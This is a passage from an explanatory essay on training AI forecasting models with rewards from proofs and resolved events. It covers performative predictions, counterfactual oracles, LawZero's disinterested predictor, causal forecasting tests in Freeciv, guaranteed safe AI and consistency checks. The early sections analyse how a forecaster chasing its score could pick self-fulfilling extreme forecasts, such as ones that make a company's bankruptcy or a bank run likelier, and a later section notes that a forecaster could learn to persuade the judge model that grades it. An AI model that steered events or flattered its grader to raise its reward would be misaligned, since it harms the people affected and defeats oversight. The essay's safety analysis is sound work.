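| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.2275 | 0.01 | 0.2375 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.2275 | 0.01 | 0.2375 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.04 | **0.20** |

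The total expected penalty is 0.2 + 0.2*p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at 0.5, the only accurate forecast. Ordinarily a forecaster can't reduce the penalty for uncertainty, but here an extreme announcement makes the event more predictable. Compared with announcing 0.5, announcing 0 reduces that penalty by 0.09 and adds only 0.04 for inaccuracy. Announcing 1 scores just as well, although it makes the company four times as likely to fail as announcing 0 does.

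Weaker influence also distorts the forecast. If announcing a probability *p* makes the actual chance 0.49 + 0.3*p*, the accurate forecast is 70%, but announcing 85% gives the best expected score and raises the actual chance to only 74.5%. Changing the scoring rule helps somewhat. In the bankruptcy example, the logarithmic score is best when the announced forecast is about 17% or 83%, instead of 0 or 100%, but the actual chances are then about 30% and 70%.

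Oesterheld and colleagues proved that when forecasts can change events, every strictly proper scoring rule has a situation in which only one forecast is accurate and a different one scores better. Under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate unless it is at an extreme. For yes-or-no questions, they could design rules that keep the error as small as they liked, but these rules are impractical because they make accuracy enormously more important at some probabilities than at others. With three or more outcomes, no rule can keep the error arbitrarily small. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also found that proper scoring rules can reward manipulation, and constructed a simple class of rules that avoids it in a model that includes audits.

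Accuracy alone would not make such a forecaster harmless. In another of Oesterheld and colleagues' examples, a newspaper's AI predicts the probability of a bank run, and forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate because readers' reactions would make the run that likely. The expected Brier scores are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09, where lower is better. The scoring rule therefore favours 10% and 90% equally over 60%, and gives the forecaster no reason to choose 10% over 90%, even though the bank would probably survive only with the 10% forecast.

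This result about incentives applies to a forecaster that can tell how its announcements affect events and chooses them to maximize its score. It does not show that any existing model behaves this way.

### Past events cannot respond

The simplest way to keep forecasts from changing events is to train models on events that have already happened. Nothing a model writes in 2026 can affect a bankruptcy in 2025, so backtesting gives it no reward for influence. However, the answers to backtested questions can leak. Live forecasting avoids leaks because the outcome doesn't exist yet, but a published forecast can change it.

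This reply assumes that developers train only on the past. They would bring the incentive back if they kept training on the results of published forecasts, or if they released whichever version scored best on them. A model trained on the past may also be inaccurate once people rely on it. If the company in the example had a 40% chance of bankruptcy without any forecast, publishing the model's forecast of 40% would raise the chance to 44%.

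Oesterheld and colleagues show that some procedures for learning from live events lead to accurate forecasts. One such procedure repeatedly adjusts the forecast to match the chance that the last announcement produced. In the bankruptcy example, announcing 90% produces an actual chance of 74%. The system then announces 74%, followed by about 64% and 59%, and eventually settles at 50%.

GRPO should have similar protection if it scores every forecast in a group against the same outcome. A more predictable event improves all the scores in the group, so most of the improvement cancels out when they are compared. A method that compared scores across different events would not have this protection.

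### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a way to train on live events without rewarding influence. An oracle, in their sense, is an AI system that does nothing except answer questions. Theirs works as follows:

1. The oracle gives its answer, and a random draw decides whether to hide it.
2. In most cases people read the answer, and the oracle gets a reward of zero whatever happens.
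3. In a small share of cases nobody ever reads it. An automated system waits for the outcome and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule.

The oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing by trying to influence readers. It does best by predicting what would happen if nobody saw its answer, which is why Armstrong and O'Rourke call it a counterfactual oracle.

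They illustrated this drawback in a simulation with 26 fictional companies. When the oracle's profit forecast was public, a company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would have made 6 and the oracle predicted 6, the actual profit was 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. An accurate public forecast would have been 10.5, but training did not reward the oracle for giving it. With training, the oracle's error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but its error on public forecasts did not.

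The design assumes that nobody can manipulate the automated scoring system, which makes resolver errors more serious. It also needs questions with precise, measurable answers. To ask whether a medical treatment works, people must be willing to test it even when they can't see the oracle's answer. They also must not ask a second oracle a question after the first oracle's answer is hidden, because the first oracle might factor in that step and predict a world in which people act on the second one's answer.

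Training is also slow because only hidden answers produce a reward. If the draw hides one answer in 100, the system needs 500,000 questions to get 5,000 useful outcomes.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

LawZero, an AI safety organization led by Yoshua Bengio, wants to build a predictor that has no preferences about what happens. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) write that the predictor should predict what a forecast will cause but not choose the forecast because of those effects.

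The main rule is that no part of the training process may reward, penalize, rank or select a predictor because of the consequences of releasing its answers. The predictor learns from a fixed collection of data, and its target is the probability that follows from that data and a neutral starting point. If its published answers affect events, those events can enter the data for a later training run as ordinary observations, but they can't change the current run. The rule also covers the choice between versions of a model, so a company would break it by releasing the version with the best record on live events.

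The data also records each statement as a claim made by a particular source on a particular date. If a newspaper article says a treaty is permanent, the data records "this newspaper claimed on this date that the treaty is permanent", and the predictor separately estimates whether the claim is true. This should keep the predictor from repeating whatever people often write.

To deal with performative predictions, LawZero separates prediction from publication. The predictor answers questions such as "If you announced 30%, how likely would bankruptcy be?" In the earlier example, the answer would be 38%. Ordinary software then looks for an announcement that equals the probability the predictor gives for it, which is 50% in that example. In the bank-run example, the software would find three such announcements and choose between them by explicit criteria that people can inspect, such as safety.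 If none exists, it can pick the announcement with the smallest mismatch. A separate check withholds an answer if the predictor's estimate of the probability that it will cause harm is too high.

This method works only if the predictor answers the "if you announced" questions correctly. *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), calls that an open problem. A predictor can't learn to do this from history alone if nobody has ever published forecasts that so many people followed.

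Bengio and colleagues also address the worry that training might produce a dangerous predictor by accident. They prove an upper limit on the probability:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

*R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those that do equally well on the training objective, before training makes some more likely than others. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If one predictor in a billion were dangerous and training made such predictors at most 1,000 times as common, the probability would be at most one in a million.

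Those numbers are illustrative, and the strength of the guarantee depends on the real values. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated false answers, which are unlikely to arise by chance, and that *C* is small because training never rewards such coordination. Both arguments are plausible, but neither is based on measurement. The bankruptcy example also shows that there can be an incentive to distort a single forecast without any coordination. A small *R* doesn't prevent that kind of error, so the training rule has to.

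The proof does not cover harm from honest mistakes or from people who misuse accurate predictions. It also assumes that nobody has chosen the data to steer the predictor, and that the data contains enough information to recognize the relevant dangers. The method for labelling claims and facts exists only as a list of requirements. Every forecasting model described above started from an ordinary pretrained language model, but LawZero does not plan to start from one. Bengio and colleagues suggest fine-tuning a pretrained model with their objective as an experiment, which could show whether the approach makes forecasts safer or more accurate before anyone builds the full system.

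## Questions that no proof or event will settle

A claim can supply a training reward only if someone can state it exactly, a verdict on it exists, and that verdict arrives during training and answers the question people meant to ask.

| Kind of claim | Example | What could settle it | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem | There are infinitely many prime numbers | An accepted proof | Nothing, if the translation into Lean is right |
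| Near event | The governing party will win next month's election | The official result | Nothing, if the resolver reads it correctly |
| Conditional whose condition never comes true | If the opposition wins, it will cut income tax within a year (it loses) | Nothing | No verdict ever exists |
| Cause | The tax cut raised employment | Employment with the cut compared with employment without it | Only one of the two figures can be observed |
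| Event decades away | Americans will catch half as many colds in 2040 as they do now | Health statistics from 2040 | The verdict comes too late for training |
| Moral judgement | Rich countries ought to admit more refugees | A proof, but only from moral premises | People dispute the premises, and no observation settles them |
| Conceptual argument | A program that copied the workings of a brain would be conscious | Nothing that both sides accept | Nobody has an exact definition of "conscious" that doesn't assume the answer |

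Some of these failures are only practical. The health statistics for 2040 will eventually exist, and Forethought describes the ground truth for very long-run forecasts as well defined but hard to access. The failures in the last two rows would remain however long developers waited.

### Conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast, written P(Y | X), gives the probability that event Y happens if event X does. Prediction markets refund bets on such a question if X doesn't happen, as Alexander (2026) explains in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. A developer can likewise drop the question from training then. A proper scoring rule still favours the honest answer, because it scores only the cases in which X happened.

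If conditions come true one time in ten and the other questions are dropped, a developer needs 50,000 questions to get 5,000 scored forecasts. The remaining questions are also a skewed sample. Governments seldom adopt policies that they expect to end badly, so a model would get plenty of practice with cautious policies and little with reckless ones, where a warning would be most useful.

Probability theory offers a way to avoid dropping any questions:

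P(Y | X) = P(X and Y) / P(X)

Both quantities on the right are ordinary forecasts, which always resolve. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a country will leave a currency union, and a 1% chance that it will leave and its banks will fail. The chance that its banks will fail if it leaves is then 50%. But if a model puts the second figure at 1.5%, the answer becomes 75%. Training on ordinary questions would hardly correct that mistake, because it adds an average Brier penalty of only 0.005², or 0.000025. A difference 80 times larger already takes tens of thousands of questions to detect.

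According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems in about late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The systems seemed not to fully understand conditional questions. The experts Alexander spoke to expect gradual improvement, and they think AI systems still trail the top superforecasters on conditional questions, although Wilson found no reliable difference between bots and professionals on ordinary ones. Alexander gives no figures for the gap between conditional and ordinary questions, and the systems tested are now old. The institute is working on a new test that should measure the gap better.

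### When a correct conditional forecast misleads

Even a perfect conditional forecast can fail to show whether one event would cause another. Alexander gives the example of asking whether the US economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026. The answer can be yes even if the Democrats do no harm, because voters tend to punish the party in power for a bad economy, and a bad economy often lasts.

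A hypothetical example shows how much the forecast can mislead. Suppose half of 1,000 elections are held in a bad economy. The opposition wins 80% of those and 20% of the others, and an opposition victory always lowers the chance of a bad economy a year later by 10 percentage points.

| Economy at the election | Opposition wins | Bad economy a year later | Opposition loses | Bad economy a year later |
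|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 400 | 260 (65%) | 100 | 75 (75%) |
| Good | 100 | 15 (15%) | 400 | 100 (25%) |
| All elections | 500 | 275 (55%) | 500 | 175 (35%) |

The correct conditional forecasts are 55% if the opposition wins and 35% if it loses. They suggest that an opposition win raises the risk by 20 points, when a win actually lowers it by 10. A model trained on outcomes would learn to predict 55% and 35%, and more data would only bring it closer to those figures.

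The causal question is what would happen if something unrelated to the economy, such as a lottery, decided the winner. Researchers write this as P(Y | do(X)). In the example, half of the opposition's victories would then come in a bad economy, so the chance of a bad economy after a victory would be the average of 65% and 15%, or 40%. After a loss, it would be the average of 75% and 25%, or 50%.

That calculation recovers the true effect by comparing elections held in the same economic conditions. The experts Alexander interviewed suggest doing this on a large scale, by asking an AI for a separate forecast under every combination of relevant circumstances. Ten yes-or-no circumstances make 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a person to work through but manageable for a computer. At least one company is already trying something similar, though Alexander knows of no study of how well it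 works.

The method gives the right answer only if the list includes everything that affects both the election and the later economy and leaves out results of the election, such as the new government's budget. Choosing the list requires causal knowledge, and no outcome will show whether the choice was right. Most of the 1,024 combinations will also never occur, so nobody will be able to check most of the separate forecasts.

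Alexander had earlier suggested on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, simply asking an AI forecaster the causal question the user has in mind, even though nobody can grade the answer. Commercial products already offer something like this. FutureSearch's documentation page *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* directs users to a separate function when they control the condition, such as how much to fund a project. This keeps users from confusing the conditional question with the causal one, but it doesn't provide a reward for answering the causal one well.

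Randomized trials can answer some causal questions. A trial assigns a drug by chance, so the difference in outcomes between the two groups estimates the drug's effect. A developer can therefore train a model on a causal question by posing it as a forecast, such as "Will the treated group have fewer heart attacks?" Trials can't measure the effects of national elections or wars, because nobody can randomize which party wins or whether two countries go to war.

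### Replaying history in Freeciv

Freeciv is an open-source strategy game in which civilizations found cities, trade, do research and fight. A researcher can play on from a saved game both with and without a single change, and observe what happens in each case. Alexander describes the Forecasting Research Institute's plan to use the game to measure how well AI systems make ordinary, conditional and causal forecasts.

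The institute had already published a pilot, *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), which gave models a report on a game at turn 60 and asked about later turns. In some copies of the game, the researchers switched one civilization to a republican government or added 500 gold to its treasury. All nine models in the comparison forecast the altered games better when they took the change into account. But when forecasts depended on the new government, Claude Opus 4.5's Brier score was 0.360, worse than always answering 50%, compared with 0.169 for its ordinary forecasts. Its score was 0.165 when the "if" clause described no real change, so the conditional wording alone did not explain the worse result. Lee, Merrill and Karger call these tests demonstrations, too small to measure causal forecasting properly.

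In October, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) followed with a larger test, *CivWorldBench*, which used 475 game worlds and eleven models. They edited saved games, for example by changing a treasury, a civilization's personality or the frequency of disasters. They also made placebo edits, which should have had almost no effect. Each model forecast the game with and without an edit, and the difference between the two forecasts was its prediction of the edit's effect.

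The main score is 1 for predicting every effect exactly and 0 for predicting that nothing will change. If an edit raises a quantity by 10 and the model predicts 25, the error of 15 is larger than the effect, and the score is 1 − 15/10 = −0.5. In the basic test, all eleven models did worse than if they had predicted no change, with scores from −0.08 for Claude Opus 5 to −0.65 for gpt-oss-120b.

Most models predicted the direction of an edit's effect better than chance. However, Li and colleagues found that the models overreacted to being told about an edit and changed their forecasts as much for placebos as for real edits. GLM-5.3 was the best of the eleven models at ordinary forecasts of quantities, but it came second on the main score and eighth at predicting the direction of an edit's effect. Skill at ordinary forecasting was therefore an unreliable guide to skill at causal forecasting.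 This bears on whether training on events will improve a model's answers to questions that events can't settle, though the test compared existing models and didn't train any.

Knowing the mechanism helped greatly. GPT-5.6 Sol scored −0.60 by itself and +0.13 with tools and a manual of the game's rules and regularities. A perfect forecaster would score only about +0.39, because chance also affects the games.

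Every branch of a Freeciv game has an outcome, so a developer could use the game to reward causal forecasts as well as test them. A researcher could replay the same position many times and score a forecast against how often the event happened, which would remove most of the luck in a single outcome. But the skill may not transfer to real events. The computer players in Freeciv follow fixed rules, and their default behaviour was so simple that Li and colleagues had to modify the game to make most personality traits matter. Real voters and generals change their behaviour when they learn what others expect of them. Models' overall scores in the game tracked their scores on real forecasting tests, but those tests contain no verdicts on causal claims, so they can't show that skill at causal forecasting transfers.

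### Events decades away

Training a model on 20-year forecasts by backtesting would require one built without any text from the last 20 years. Forethought suggests building language models with strict historical cutoffs, which would make this possible. A model built only on text written by the end of 2006 could forecast events up to 2026 and then be trained on what happened. But developers would have to build it from scratch on less text, and there would still be few independent cases, since only six separate 20-year periods fit between 1900 and 2020.

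For now, long-range forecasts can only be compared with one another. Astral Codex Ten asked two AI forecasting systems whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. They gave probabilities of 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. The agreement suggests that the forecasts weren't careless, but all three may be wrong for the same reason, such as relying on the same history of failed vaccines.

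The same two systems put the chance of a US–China treaty to slow AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres, at 1% and 2.2%. Alexander, who supports such a treaty, disregarded these figures because the event was so unlike those the systems had forecast well. No track record exists that could show whether this was sound judgement or wishful thinking.

One response is to look for nearer events that bear on the distant one. From 2022 to 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried this for the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. It interviewed experts to find questions that would resolve sooner and whose answers would change a forecaster's mind. Eight superforecasters then said how they would revise their forecasts for 2100 after each possible answer. The institute reports that, judged by these revisions, the new questions that resolve in 2030 were on average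 nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting sites.

A model could train on the 2030 questions once they resolve. But the link from 2030 to 2100 is a set of conditional forecasts by the same eight people, and it can't be checked before 2100. The method reduces how much of the question rests on judgement and makes that part easier to see.

### When the past stops being a guide

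A model trained on frequent, fast-resolving questions learns how events usually go. But the most important forecasts often concern the moment when a pattern breaks, and more capable models can do worse on these. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, tested about 30 models on simulated epidemics in which infections grow exponentially until a public-health measure reverses them. The models saw only the growth and forecast a range of possible values for later days. Models with higher general capability tended to forecast less accurately (a correlation of −0.62). When growth was linear before the same kind of reversal, the correlation was +0.61.

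Real data gave similar results. For measles in US states between 1928 and 1962, more capable models forecast better two weeks ahead (+0.64) and worse 20 weeks ahead (−0.41). The same reversal appeared for COVID-19, for house prices before the 2000s crash and for hyperinflation, but not for influenza, whose epidemics grow less explosively. More capable models recognized the exponential growth and extended it further. In a forecast of Brazilian prices in the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform might stop the inflation but still followed the trend, and its central estimates were roughly seven million times too high.

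The usual yes-or-no questions don't reveal this failure. If a model predicts with certainty that prices will pass some level and they don't, the Brier penalty is 1, whether the model expected them to pass it narrowly or by a factor of a million. When Merrill and colleagues tested models on long-range Freeciv questions, more capable models did better on yes-or-no questions but worse when scored on whole ranges of values. Training only on yes-or-no outcomes would do little to correct such extreme estimates. Telling the models what the numbers represented removed the problem for COVID-19 but had no effect for hyperinflation, even though the models could identify the crises when asked.

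Forecasts of AI progress have gone wrong in the opposite direction. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. Each of these seven famous mathematical problems carried a million-dollar prize. On September 8, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented an AI-generated solution to one of them, with a Lean proof. On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, announced a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean. The day after Alpöge's announcement, independent mathematicians announced that several proof checkers had accepted every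 step.

A single miss is evidence against the forecasters, though it doesn't prove them wrong. A forecaster who had said 50% would have given the outcome ten times the probability they did, so the miss should shift the odds between the two by a factor of ten in that forecaster's favor.

Many other forecasts were wrong too. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, describes a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem of this kind. Todd was more optimistic than most and had put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027. Todd also expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

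These misses are weaker evidence than the same number of independent misses would be, because they share a cause. If AI improves faster than expected, it beats forecasts about mathematics, programming and revenue at once. Forecasters also got some things right. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%, though the median forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, was 20 points too low. Todd and most other forecasters also correctly expected no large effect on employment or GDP so far.

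Todd attributes part of the error to hedging between a recent, faster trend and a return to the older, slower one. In the epidemics, hedging would have been right, and the capable models hedged too little. A model trained on the outcomes of 2026 would learn to raise its forecasts of AI progress, which will help if the fast trend continues and hurt if it stops. One history can't show whether models should generally hedge more or less.

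### Proofs about the physical world

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result is a certain theorem about the equations that describe how fluids flow, not about real fluids. The proof shows that the equations can "blow up", in the words of Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), meaning that in some cases the predicted speed grows without limit in a finite time. No real water will do this. Water consists of molecules, while the equations treat it as perfectly continuous, so they stop being accurate at very small scales.

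The best-known proposal to use proofs for safety in the physical world is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio. It has three parts:

- **A world model** describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world.
- **A safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier** produces a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or a proven limit on the probability that it won't.

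Suppose an AI system controls an insulin pump. In the world model, one unit of insulin lowers a patient's blood sugar by 1 to 3 points, and the specification requires that blood sugar never fall below 4. At a level of 7, the verifier can prove that one unit is safe, because 7 − 3 = 4. But suppose the patient has been running, and the unit lowers the level by 4 points, to a dangerous 3. No proof checker could have caught this, because the proof was valid and the error was in the world model.

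Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that nobody can build adequate models for the threats that matter most. Biology and other sciences of complex systems have no complete set of rules for deducing what will happen. Even with such rules, a proof would require accurate data about the starting conditions, which nobody can measure in enough detail. For example, proving that a DNA-synthesis machine will never make anything harmful would require modeling what any possible molecule could do inside a human body.

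Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, answered this and other criticisms in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She argued that the guarantees were always relative to a model, as they are when engineers certify a bridge or an aircraft. In her view, a model can include uncertainty, and it can cover a limited task, such as running part of a power grid, instead of the whole world.

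These replies work best for narrow systems, and they have a drawback. In the pump example, a cautious designer could widen the range from 1–3 points to 0–6 to allow for exercise. The proof would then cover the runner, but it would also forbid any insulin at a level of 7, because the level could fall to 1. As a model admits more possibilities, its guarantee becomes more trustworthy but the system can do less. For a controller with few ways to affect the world, the guarantee may be trustworthy enough while the system remains useful. For an AI system that talks to millions of people, the model would have to predict how they will respond, and the specification would have to define harm. Dickson's objection seems right for such systems, at least for now.

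Predictions can test a world model in a way that proofs can't. If an insulin pump's model is wrong about exercise, it will forecast blood sugar after exercise badly, and engineers can correct the model. In principle, they could check the model against events and use a proof checker to verify what follows from it. But most observations come from ordinary conditions, and safety guarantees matter most in rare ones, where there is little data.

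### Values and concepts

A proof checker can examine a moral argument once someone writes down its premises. Lean, for example, could verify that factory farming is wrong if causing needless suffering is wrong and factory farming causes needless suffering. Someone who rejects the conclusion can still reject a premise, and the checker can't determine which premises are true. Formal proof can still help with such questions. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in the 1950s that no method of combining individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking can meet a short list of conditions that each look reasonable. People therefore know that they have to give up at least one condition, but the proof doesn't determine which one.

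Forecasting fails differently, because it replaces a moral question with one about opinion. A developer can ask a model whether most people will consider factory farming wrong in 2060, and a poll can resolve the question. But majorities have approved of slavery, so the poll would not show whether factory farming is wrong. A model trained on such questions would learn which moral views spread, including those that spread because they are convenient or well argued.

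People who disagree about whether a program can be conscious may still predict the same events. One person thinks that a program copying a brain would feel pain, and another thinks that it would only behave as if it did, but both expect it to cry out when damaged. Their forecasts get the same score, so training on those scores can't favour either view.

### How much can be broken into checkable parts

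Supporters of checkable rewards can reply that few practical questions consist entirely of values or concepts. Whether a city should build a tram line depends on its cost and ridership, which can be forecast, and on whether the timetable is feasible, which a proof can settle. The psychologist Philip Tetlock took this approach to expert judgement in the 1980s. Experts disagreed about how the Cold War was going, and nobody could settle that directly, so Tetlock collected their testable predictions and waited to see whether they came true. Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that the specialists barely did better than chance. Their results discredited many confident explanations, although the disagreements themselves remained unsettled.

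Sceptics reply that the part left over can decide the answer. Suppose forecasters agree that the tram line will cost $400 million and save 10 million hours of travel. The city should build it if an hour is worth $50, which makes the benefit $500 million, but not if an hour is worth $30, which makes it $300 million. Economists can break the problem down further by observing what travellers pay to save time. But poorer people pay less, and whether their hours should therefore count for less is a moral question.

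One test is whether people would still disagree about a question if they agreed on every part of it that can be checked. In many disputes in engineering, medicine and economic policy, much of the disagreement would disappear, so better forecasts and proofs would be very useful. The disagreement over the tram line would disappear unless differences in values were enough to change the decision. But people could agree on every line of a digital mind's program and everything it will ever do, and still disagree almost as much about whether it is conscious.

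Breaking a question into parts also creates a new opportunity for persuasion. Someone has to choose and combine the parts, and neither signal measures how well they do it. If a model has an excellent forecasting record, readers may also trust its choice of $50 an hour, even though neither signal tested it.

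## Attempts to reach questions without a verdict

Developers have two main ways to train a model for questions that no proof or event will settle. They can check one aspect of an answer, such as whether a set of forecasts obeys the laws of probability. They can also train the model on questions that do have verdicts and hope it becomes equally careful with the rest.

### Checking forecasts against one another

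Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that a country will leave a currency union by 2040 and a 55% chance that it won't. We can find the mistake before 2040, because the two probabilities must add up to 100%. Someone betting at these odds would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the country leaves, and 55 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it stays. Only one ticket can pay out, so they would lose 15 cents either way. A trade that guarantees a profit, as this one does for the seller, is called arbitrage.

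*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2025) tested models on ten rules of this kind. The table shows five of them.

| Rule | Requirement | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 60% that the country leaves, 55% that it doesn't |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of one question get the same probability | 40% that it "leaves", 50% that it "exits" |
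| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) is no higher than P(B) | 50% that a candidate wins by at least five points, 40% by at least one |
| And–or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B) | 50% for rain on each of two days, 30% for both, 90% for at least one |
| Conditional | P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B if A) | 2% that the country leaves, 50% that its banks fail if it does, 1.5% for both |

To compare violations of different rules, Paleka and colleagues imagine a trader who can move the model's probabilities to better values. For each probability moved from *p*₀ to *p*, the trader earns ln(*p*/*p*₀) if the event happens and ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*₀)) if it doesn't. The size of a violation is the largest profit the trader can guarantee. If the model gives an event the probability *a* and its negation the probability *b*, this is

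−2 ln(√(*a*(1 − *b*)) + √((1 − *a*)*b*))

If a model gives 60% and 55%, the violation is 0.023, which the trader earns by moving the probabilities to about 52.6% and 47.4%. Paleka and colleagues count a violation of 0.01 or more as a failure, and giving 50% and 60% produces roughly that much. Errors near 0% or 100% count for more. A model that gives 89% and 1% misses the correct total by ten points, as one that gives 50% and 60% does, but its violation is about 0.057.

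OpenAI's o1-mini failed the negation rule on 58% of the pairs based on questions from forecasting sites. Across the forecasters in the study, larger violations correlated with worse Brier scores, at 0.62 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.49 on questions from news articles. Violations of the conditional rule were among the best predictors of the scores, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.71. But more capable models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Error rates on a general knowledge exam also correlated with the Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38, so the overall consistency measure predicted them only slightly better than the exam did.

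Making a forecaster more consistent may not make it more accurate, even if good forecasters tend to be consistent. Paleka and colleagues built a system that asked GPT-4o-mini related questions and replaced its answers with the trader's values. The forecasts became more consistent on the rules used for the repair, but not reliably on other rules, and their accuracy did not reliably improve. A model trained only for consistency could also learn to answer 50% to every question, which is useless but satisfies several of the rules.

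Breaking one of the ten rules proves that at least one forecast is wrong, but forecasts that satisfy all ten can still all be wrong. If a forecaster bases every prediction about an election on one poll that badly overstates the opposition's support, its forecasts of the winner, the margin and the number of seats can be consistent with each other and all be wrong in the same direction.

### What repairing inconsistencies adds

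A consistency rule can show that two forecasts conflict without showing which one to change. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* uses the example of a candidate who is given a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. The smallest repair changes both figures to 45%. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already right. The repair still reduces the total squared error from 0.04 to 0.025, but somebody who asked only about the one-point margin gets a worse forecast.

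The researchers therefore trained a model to read the reasoning behind each forecast before revising it. For every original question, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote about six related ones. GPT-5.1 researched and forecast each question separately, and a smaller Qwen model then read the whole set and revised the forecasts. Training gave about equal weight to accuracy on questions with known outcomes, consistency, and staying close to the original forecasts.

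On 1,587 later questions, the Brier score improved from 0.152 to 0.138, and violations fell by 82–90%, depending on the rule. The table compares this method with simpler versions and alternatives. Its last column covers sets of forecasts that should add up to 100%.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% |
| No penalty for inconsistency | −9.7% | −52% |
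| No written reasoning | −2.7% | −82% |
| GPT-5.1 revises the forecasts, without training | −5.8% | −18% |
| Average of ten forecasts of the same question | −6.6% | −42% |
| Smallest repair that satisfies the rules | −2.8% | −100% |

The penalty for inconsistency made the forecasts more consistent but no more accurate. Most of the improvement in accuracy depended on the written reasoning. The untrained GPT-5.1 and the average of ten forecasts were not significantly less accurate than the full method. So a second look at the evidence may help even on questions that have no outcomes to train on, though researchers can confirm that it helps only on questions that have outcomes.

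### Scoring the method instead of the result

Another approach is to reward a forecaster for sound research, which a judge can assess before the event. Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model this way in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*. The model researches a question in stages. After each stage, it writes notes on its evidence, current probability and what to look for next, then discards the pages it has read.

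A judge model, GLM-5.2, scores each stage without knowing the outcome. Its rubric covers the searches, the treatment of evidence, the inferences, the probabilities and the notes. Each of these five areas has three criteria worth up to two points, so a stage with 24 of the 30 points earns a reward of 0.8. A serious fault, such as a fabricated fact, lowers the reward to −1.

The researchers first taught the model to take notes by imitating examples, then applied the rubric rewards with GRPO or with PPO, an older reinforcement learning method. The table gives the resulting Brier scores.

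| Forecaster | ForecastBench, 229 questions | Polymarket, 126 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.198 | 0.221 |
| After imitation training | 0.192 | 0.162 |
| After rubric rewards with GRPO | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| After rubric rewards with PPO | 0.151 | 0.147 |
| Market price | – | 0.134 |

If the differences between forecasters vary as much as in Turtel and colleagues' test, a gain must be at least about 0.026 on ForecastBench or 0.035 on Polymarket to be statistically significant. Of the gains from rubric rewards, only PPO's improvement of 0.041 on ForecastBench is that large. Without the note-taking, PPO made the original model worse on Polymarket. Still, the ForecastBench result is evidence that training on a judge's opinion of the research can improve forecasts without using any outcomes.

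The grading depends partly on opinion, because people chose the rubric's criteria and GLM-5.2 judges whether a source is reliable or a probability has a "defensible basis". GLM-5.2 can check a suspicious quotation against the page it came from, but no similar check exists for whether 30% was a reasonable estimate. Unlike a resolver, GLM-5.2 also reads the forecaster's argument, so the forecaster could learn to persuade it.

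Chai and colleagues prove that rubric scores can give the same average training signal as outcomes, with less noise, but only if the scores match the results the forecaster should expect. Developers can test this condition on questions that resolve, but they would have to assume it holds for a question about consciousness or a distant century.

They use a rubric because they concluded that outcomes are a poor guide to the quality of reasoning. They examined 150 attempts at 30 Polymarket questions and found that forecasts with errors in the research were right about as often as those without. This finding could also mean that some of the errors they identified hardly matter for accuracy, which would weaken the case for the rubric, but 30 questions are too few to tell.

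Developers can also use verdicts to train the judge. *LeanPRM* (2026) used Lean to label every step of 10,634 proofs written in ordinary language, then trained models to check such proofs without Lean. On four of five tests, these models did better than models trained on human labels. The paper did not compare Lean's labels with a judge model's labels of the same proofs, so part of the improvement may come from the choice of proofs. The trained checkers are still models, so a persuasive falsehood could fool them, and these tests don't show whether they can judge arguments outside mathematics.

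### What forecasting practice changed elsewhere

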